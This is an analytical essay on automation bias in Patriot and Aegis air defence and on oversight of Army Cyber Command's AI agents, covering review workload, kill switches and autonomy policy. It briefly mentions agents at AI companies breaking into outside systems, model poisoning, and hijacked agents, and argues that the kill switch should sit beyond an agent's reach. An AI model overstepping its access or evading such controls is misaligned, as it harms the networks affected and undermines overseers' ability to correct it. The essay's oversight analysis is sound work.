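In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so the automatic default can't explain every error. Kahn and colleagues attribute these confirmations to automation bias. A crew with a minute to decide, little outside information and no practice with false alarms had hardly any basis for overriding the system. Switching from automatic to semiautomatic mode therefore does little if the organisation still trains people to accept the system's output.

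The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had atrophied. Those years began with the 1991 Gulf War, and Kahn and colleagues count Patriot's success in that war among the reasons crews trusted it. But the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes Patriots firing at false targets in that war too.

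In the other shootdown, on 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the headquarters that coordinated air defence. The headquarters also designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so the second opinion didn't correct the mistake. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Between the two shootdowns, on 25 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had targeted the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

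The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, improving how air-defence systems share information, and repairing the encrypted identification system. The identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Since the fault was known, the Army could have trained crews to expect that friendly aircraft would sometimes fail to reply.

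### Sailors who learn to doubt

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that the identification equipment may be faulty. If a contact doesn't reply, the manual advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at it. It also makes clear that the people on watch are responsible.

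But the same manual tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. Training operators to doubt their equipment doesn't improve safety if the rule for doubtful cases is to shoot, so an Aegis crew following the manual might well have fired on the silent Tornado too.

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

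It is unclear whether the crew distrusted the system or misread it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of disuse. The 2024 comparison says only that they did not seem to recognise the information. More trust in Aegis would have helped if the crew had read the display correctly and doubted it, but if they misread it under fire, they needed a clearer display or someone outside the fight to check it.

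The 1991 manual also came out three years after the shootdown, so it can't show how the Navy had trained the *Vincennes* crew. The death tolls don't show which service's approach is safer. Judging that would require knowing how many harmless aircraft each system tracked and how many real attacks each stopped.

### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

Survey experiments can vary the advice while keeping the task the same. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified version of the air-defence problem. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz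 and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better calibrated.

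The curve measures how often people followed advice, and doing so was often the right choice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The result is therefore better evidence about who takes a machine's advice in general than about who takes it when it is bad.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those figures include trials where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

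Cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of trials seems too high for that. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 trials should have included AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the participant in only about half of those. The paper reports 1,592. The count therefore probably includes trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, which would greatly inflate the rejection rates.

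The lower error rate among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, and took the test three years after the public did. The gap in error rates remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background, neither of which predicted errors. Military training or the academy's selection of students may explain it. None of the cadets faced an incoming missile, and the test could not measure errors of omission.

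Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as having passed extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Relying more on the tested adviser was sensible, since the cadets could not know that the label was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. The difference also shows how an organisation can raise reliance on a system just by vouching for it, as the Army did with Patriot.

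### From missiles to networks

The inquiries dealt with missiles, so applying their findings to cyber units needs some justification. Analysts are often short of time because of a queue of alerts, which their unit can shorten, while a Patriot crew can't slow down a missile. The closest cyber equivalent to a missile is malware that spreads by itself. In slower intrusions, waiting can bring new evidence, as it probably would have for the Tornado.

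Most defensive cyber actions are also easier to undo. An administrator can reconnect a laptop in minutes, so software that isolates it by default does limited harm when it is wrong. Other actions are closer to firing a missile because their effects can be permanent. Wiping a server can destroy evidence, and an offensive operation can expose the unit's way into a network and prevent the unit from ever using it again.

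A wrongly closed alert may leave nothing that prompts an inquiry, whereas a shootdown is obvious, and the RAF board had wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses to examine. Even so, Patriot's problems were not corrected before a second shootdown 11 days after the first. A cyber unit has to look for its own mistakes and give someone the authority to change settings as soon as mistakes are found.

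Missile defense and cyber operations differ most in the number of decisions. About 60 Patriot batteries made the eleven engagements in 30 days, or roughly one for every 160 days a battery spent in the field. A cyber analyst may give several hundred verdicts in a shift. If four people each spent a minute on every one of 300 alerts, as an Aegis team might on a few tracks, the review would take 20 hours of work. A cyber unit has enough staff time to do that only for a short list of actions.

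Finally, the inquiries did not attribute the 2003 errors to Iraqi deception, but a cyber opponent may cause errors on purpose. The Tornado was a friendly aircraft that could not give the right code, whereas an intruder with a stolen password can log in as a legitimate user. An opponent who knows what triggers an automatic response can also imitate an attack to make the defenders disconnect their own server.

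### What a cyber unit can borrow

On a network, as in air defence, the default setting determines what happens when nobody has time to think. The Army's default suited a heavy missile attack, but it stayed in place for a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. A cyber unit could make the same mistake by switching on automatic isolation during an outbreak and leaving it on for months. Each such setting needs an expiry date or an officer who has to renew it.

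The evidence for training on failures comes from accident inquiries, which have no control group, but the 2003 findings agree on it. In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two serving officers and a researcher similarly argue that operators should learn about the machine's limits and their own tendency to trust it too much, though they draw mostly on car and airliner accidents. For a cyber unit, this would mean practising with wrong verdicts that look routine and with data missing from a tool that normally works.

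Some of the remedies transfer badly to cyber operations. The RAF board wanted narrower criteria based on the known threat, which makes sense when the enemy has a fixed stock of missiles, but an intruder can change methods to fall outside them. The Navy manual's rule of treating a contact that doesn't reply as hostile would be disastrous on a network full of old or badly configured equipment.

Authority to override the system is also useful in cyber operations, provided that the person has separate evidence. The Patriot crew could have held fire but knew little beyond the information the system had given them. A cyber unit could require that an analyst working from other records confirm the software's assessment before anyone wipes a server. As with paired sensors, the second assessment adds little if both rely on the same data.

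Such a rule might have saved Flight 655, if Aegis identified it as civilian, because the crew could not have fired on their own judgement. But it also stops some correct responses. If the software and the analyst each independently recognise 95 percent of compromised servers, both will recognise only about 90 percent. Missing those extra servers is probably acceptable when the response is to wipe them. If software isolates laptops by itself, the analyst should be able to reverse its decision without asking permission.

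## Army Cyber Command's AI agents and the limits of human review

US Army Cyber Command secures, defends and attacks computer networks, and since April 2026 it has been building AI agents to share that work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, assigned the project to a small unit, Task Force Lexington. By August, agents were searching the military's network for intruders every day. The people who supervise these agents have more time than a Patriot crew, which had about a minute to judge a single aircraft, but they have far more to judge because an agent may produce months of work in a couple of days.

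### Agents with qualification records

Task Force Lexington had eight to ten members when Eubank revealed it in August, and it had trained agents to copy human workflows in about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Each agent has a work role from the human force, such as data engineer or host analyst, who examines individual computers. Other agents serve as a red team, simulating attacks to test the Army's defences. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents by October.

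A new agent goes through much the same steps as a new soldier. Eubank describes the process in *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The agent has a job qualification record, receives training and then goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains. It starts in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and people later let it onto the Army's network and loosen its limits in steps. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

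Qualification records work for people partly because someone who can do the listed tasks can usually do similar ones, but software that passes the same tasks may fail on a case that looks only slightly different. A short test can also miss an error rate that matters at high volume. An agent that gets all 300 test cases right could still have a true error rate as high as 1 percent, which would mean 50 mistakes a day if it gives 5,000 verdicts daily.

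Retraining adds another difficulty because correcting one mistake can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, whereas a soldier who learns to handle a new case seldom forgets how to handle the old ones. A retrained agent may therefore no longer behave as it did when it qualified. The safest course would be to repeat the whole test after every retraining, which takes little effort if the test is automatic.

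Eubank's statements about supervision aren't entirely consistent. In August he said that humans were "in and on the loop", and in October he said that all work had a human in the loop. A human is in the loop only if the agent waits for approval, and an agent that reports once a day can't be waiting for approval of everything it does between reports. Most likely, agents read and sort data without approval, while people approve anything that changes a system. If so, people control the agents' actions much more closely than the analysis behind them. Eubank hasn't made clear which work needs approval.

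Eubank also said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". That mattered because AI companies had recently disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. But an agent can stay within its limits and still wrongly judge an intruder harmless. Eubank's account of retraining implies that the agents do make mistakes, though he did not say how many.

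### An 87 percent success rate

The command has published one performance figure for another of its tools, a monitoring platform called Panoptic Junction. The platform analyzes how a system is built, compares this with intelligence about current threats and directs monitoring tools to the most likely weak points. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* claims that the prototype detected malicious activity with an 87 percent success rate. In 2025 the command moved it into a 12-month pilot on working systems. By October 2026 the Army's principal cyber advisor, Brandon Pugh, put the rate at roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

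Both figures come from the Army, and neither is accompanied by a false alarm rate. Because attacks are rare, a detector that catches 87 percent of them could still produce almost entirely false alerts, depending on its false alarm rate. Its alerts could safely trigger an automatic response only if most of them were real.

The number and type of attacks in the test are also missing. If the testers used 100 attacks and the platform caught 87, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, so the rise to 90 may not be a real improvement. The missed 13 percent would matter more if those attacks used the newest methods than if they were a random selection.

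GHOSTCREW is an advisory tool for the command's human red teams. It simulates attacks, predicts which routes into a network will work and recommends what to do next, but the operatives make the final decision, FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported. The Army says this lets junior operators benefit from the insights of veterans. An error rate for GHOSTCREW would have to count both the recommended routes that fail and the workable routes it never suggests. A red team discovers that a recommended route fails as soon as it tries it, but may never notice a workable route that GHOSTCREW left out. Defenders who train against the recommended routes would then get little practice against the others.

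Another tool, NimbusAI, searches the command's main store of network data. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army Cyber Command article, quotes the captain in charge of integrating it as saying that the soldier's job shifts from looking for a threat to "assessing an already-identified threat". That probably saves a great deal of time. It also means the soldier can catch the software's false alarms but not its misses, because nothing on the screen points to a threat the software overlooked.

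### Six months of work in two days

Eubank said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder's report gives no details of the task or the quality of the result. If the claim is accurate, someone who checks the agent's work daily would have about three months of one officer's output to review each time.

Six months is about 125 working days. Suppose that checking the work properly takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand. The tenth is an assumption, since the command has published no figure. Each two-day run then needs 12.5 days of review, and if the agent runs continuously, the number of full-time reviewers it needs is

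share of the original effort × (officer's days / agent's days) = 0.1 × (125 / 2) = 6.25.

So it takes about six people to keep up with one agent. A single reviewer could keep up only if checking the work took no more than 1.6 percent of the time the officer would have spent doing it, or less than eight minutes for each day of the officer's work.

Some evidence suggests what the share might be, but none of it comes from Task Force Lexington. In November 2026 an Army captain claimed that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If people spent all 15 hours checking, the share would be 15 percent and the agent would need more than nine reviewers. At the American university whose analysts used a language-model assistant on live tickets,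 the heaviest users still spent 50 to 70 percent of the usual time on each ticket. At that rate, one agent would need 31 to 44 reviewers. This comparison probably overstates the burden, because the tickets were short investigations and the time included writing them up.

The agent is still worth having with full review. It cuts staff time tenfold, from 125 days of work to 12.5 days of checking, and one reviewer can handle the task if the command needs it only once a month. As long as people check everything, the staff time saved depends almost entirely on how quickly they can check. If the agent finished in two minutes, the review would still take 12.5 days.

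This puts pressure on the reviewers. If two people have to do the work of six, they can fall behind, which everyone will notice, or keep up by spending a third as long on each item. The shorter checks may go unnoticed because the daily meeting would still take place.

### Full review, samples and consequences

A unit that can't check all of an agent's work has to choose what to leave unchecked. Suppose the officer's six months of work consisted of 10,000 judgements about whether particular computers showed signs of an intruder. Each would take six minutes to make by hand, or 36 seconds to check. Suppose also that the agent gets 100 of them wrong, that 10 of those errors could cause serious harm, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they look at. That catch rate is optimistic when only one item in a hundred is wrong.

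With full review, reviewers check all 10,000 judgements. With sampling, they check a random 5 percent. With review by consequence, they check the 400 judgements that concern important servers or would lead to an action. In this example, those 400 contain 9 of the 10 serious errors and 4 of the minor ones. The reviewers spend three minutes on each of the 400 and catch 90 percent of the errors in them.

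| | Items checked | Reviewer days | Errors caught (of 100) | Serious errors caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 12.5 | 80 | 8 |
| Random sample | 500 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Review by consequence | 400 | 2.5 | about 12 | about 8 |

Sampling stops few individual errors, but it does measure how often the agent is wrong. A reviewer who found 4 errors in 500 sampled items could estimate that the rate of detectable errors was probably between 0.3 and 2 percent. The governance board needs a figure like this before it lets a task run unsupervised. Review by consequence can't provide one, because the 400 items it selects aren't typical of the rest.

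Reviewing the important items and sampling the others would take about three person-days for each two-day run, so two people could keep up. The invented numbers are biased towards this combination because they are based on the assumption that people can tell in advance which judgements matter. If the agent sorts the items and mistakes a fuel-scheduling server for a spare one, it will also put that mistake among the items that people only sample. People, or at least a separate system, should therefore keep the list of important servers. Small decisions can also add up. Isolating 200 laptops in an hour could shut down a headquarters, even though isolating one is trivial, so the agent should have to stop and ask once it passes a set number.

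The Pentagon already ties human review to the consequences of an error in one area, AI-assisted software development. Its guidance, which took effect in September 2026, requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But it also requires all AI-written code to go through the same or similar review and testing as human-written code. Programmers can run automated tests on a change before it does any harm, but there is no equivalent test for a verdict that a computer is clean.

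### Project Griffin and a server that matters

Most of the work so far has been analysis, where a mistake does harm only if it leads someone to act wrongly or fail to act. Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, is meant to let agents respond to attacks. It grew out of an April 2026 exercise in which AI and security companies discussed how agents could fend off continuous cyberattacks during an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). The Army received 108 proposals and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October. Their awards total $2.6 million (Harper, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, 2026). That is enough for a prototype, and the Army has announced no results.

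The Army's request to industry describes the system's design more clearly than its performance. The system should respond automatically when suspicious activity passes a set threshold, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Administrators must be able to adjust the confidence thresholds that determine each level of response. They also get a "master kill switch" for pending actions at the higher levels, an "undo" function and a full record of what the system did, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

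In a hypothetical case, an agent estimates at one in the morning that there is a 70 percent chance a server has been compromised. The server holds the delivery schedule for a fuel convoy, and the intruder, if there is one, is slowly copying files. The duty officer needs an hour to wake up, look at the evidence and reach the right decision.

With the officer in the loop, the server stays connected for that hour, so an intruder gets another hour of copying if it is compromised, and nothing is lost if it is clean. With the officer on the loop, the agent isolates the server at once. The unit then loses a compromised server an hour earlier, but it loses a clean one for two hours, one until the officer decides and another to reconnect and test it.

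Suppose an hour of copying does 10 points of harm. On a quiet night, an hour without the server does 2 points of harm, but while the convoy is moving it does 20. Malware that destroys data would do 100 points of harm an hour. The expected harm under each arrangement is then:

| | Officer in the loop | Officer on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, intruder copying files | 7 | 2.6 |
| Convoy moving, intruder copying files | 7 | 26 |
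| Convoy moving, malware destroying data | 70 | 26 |

The better arrangement changes twice although the server, the agent and the 70 percent stay the same. If *I* is the harm an intruder does in an hour and *M* the harm from an hour without the server, isolating first is better when the chance of compromise exceeds

2*M* / (*I* + *M*).

On the quiet night, the formula gives 33 percent. With the convoy moving and the intruder only copying files, it gives more than 100 percent, so no level of confidence would justify isolating the server before the officer looks. A threshold that administrators can set by hand is useful only if someone changes it when the convoy leaves. The network staff who control the setting may not know the convoy's timetable, so the logistics unit would have to tell them or mark the server.

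A milder action can avoid most of the conflict. Project Griffin's planned responses include temporary firewall blocks, which could cut off the outside address receiving the files without delaying the convoy. If a block did only half a point of harm an hour and stopped the copying, it would be worth using whenever the chance of an intrusion was above about 10 percent. An intruder with a second way out would get around the block, but it would still give the officer time to investigate.

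The planned safeguards give the server only limited protection. The kill switch stops pending actions, so someone has to be awake and suspect a mistake before the agent isolates the server. "Undo" can reconnect the server but can't recover two hours of missed deliveries. The agents also become targets. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed. An intruder who took over an agent that can isolate computers could use it to shut down the convoy's server without writing any malware. The kill switch should therefore run on a system that the agent can't reach.

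### Who may let an agent act

Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons doesn't settle how much freedom these agents can have, at least in the version issued in 2023. That policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion is older than the 2023 version. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the update, noted that cyber weapons were exempt from the demanding senior review that other autonomous weapons had to pass. It also pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in department policy.

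The exclusion leaves other laws and security rules in force, but it means the directive does not require Eubank's command to keep a human in the loop. The command chose that practice and could change it without violating the directive. The board that approves unsupervised tasks may have more influence on how freely an agent can act than the best-known Pentagon policy on autonomy.

The policy may also have changed. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. A newer directive could treat cyber agents differently. Targeting doctrine has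 already moved towards on-the-loop supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revision approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Officials in the cyber forces disagree about whether a person must approve each action. Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser of the Department of the Air Force, gave the strictest answer in October. "The human must always make a decision", she said, according to MeriTalk, and AI should only present the information. Taken literally, this would rule out any response that takes effect before a person has looked at it, including the temporary firewall block. The rule is sound for wiping a server, where a mistake is permanent, but when malware spreads in minutes,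 waiting for approval could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants to introduce automatic action in stages. At first, people would review and approve AI-written response rules. Later, some of those rules would take effect as soon as the AI proposed them. He told MeriTalk that the department is not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions by itself at scale, because it can't be confident that the decisions are sound or that an adversary hasn't hijacked the system.

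Reviewers would have much less work if they approved rules instead of individual actions. Suppose a rule isolates any computer that contacts a certain outside address, and it applies 500 times in a month. Reviewing each isolation for ten minutes would take 83 hours, while examining the rule carefully might take one. But if the address also hosts a legitimate update service, approving the rule disconnects hundreds of clean computers. Before approving the rule, a unit could run it for a week in a mode that only records which computers it would have isolated.

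Hermann also worries that someone might poison an AI model by tampering with the data it learns from. This is a problem for any staged plan, because each stage relies on the agent's record in the previous one. A poisoned agent may go wrong only in rare circumstances, so a good record doesn't rule out poisoning. The board would therefore need separate evidence about where the model and its training data came from. If the agent also learns from its own missions on a contested network, it keeps collecting new data that an intruder may have altered.

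Pugh puts more weight on the danger of moving slowly. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He argues that attackers will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts. That is a good reason to build and test agents, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is ready to act. A defender's agent that disconnects the wrong server causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants. Pugh describes responses within limits that a human operator has set, and in August he said fully autonomous action would come "perhaps in the future", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

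Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* reported that he has also suggested the limits could depend on the situation, with human oversight as the norm in peacetime and more freedom for agents in wartime. The server example supports this, since the right arrangement changed with the threat. The risk is that operators would first see the agents act freely during a large attack, without knowing how they normally behave in that mode. A unit that wants a wartime setting has to practise with it in peacetime and, as the Patriot case showed, decide who turns it off.

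None of these officials has published the measurements that would settle the matter, such as how often the agents are wrong, how long people take to correct them and how fast real attacks do damage. Until they do, Hermann's approach seems the most reasonable for actions a unit can quickly reverse, and Jones-Heath's for the few it can't.

### Keeping people able to check

Every kind of review depends on people who could have done the work themselves. Jones-Heath asked what happens to operators' skills over time "if we let AI do all the work", and said that they must keep practising without AI tools. The concern is greater for beginners. Hermann wants to automate 75 to 80 percent of a defensive operator's daily work. If a new analyst would have investigated 500 routine cases in a year and automation takes 80 percent of them, the analyst would need five years to investigate as many.

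Hermann expects to keep at least as many people and move them to harder problems, which may well teach them more per case. But someone who has seldom looked at an ordinary backup job will find it harder to notice a strange one. GHOSTCREW poses the same problem for red teams. A junior operator who follows its recommendations may perform as well as a veteran for years without acquiring the judgement to tell when the tool is wrong. Nobody has yet measured the size of this loss among the command's operators.

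Army Cyber Command planned a training event for September 2026 on the basics of AI and what it can and can't do. That should help operators supervise agents, but it doesn't replace practice at finding intruders. Junior analysts could get some of that practice by judging the cases in the random sample before seeing the agent's answers. Judging 100 cases from every two-day run would take ten hours at six minutes each, and someone senior would have to settle the disagreements.

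A unit could also work one shift a month with the agents switched off. By Eubank's figures, a continuously running agent produces about as much as 60 officers, so the people on that shift couldn't cover everything and would have to decide which servers to watch first. They would face the same decision, with less warning, if someone had to use the kill switch.
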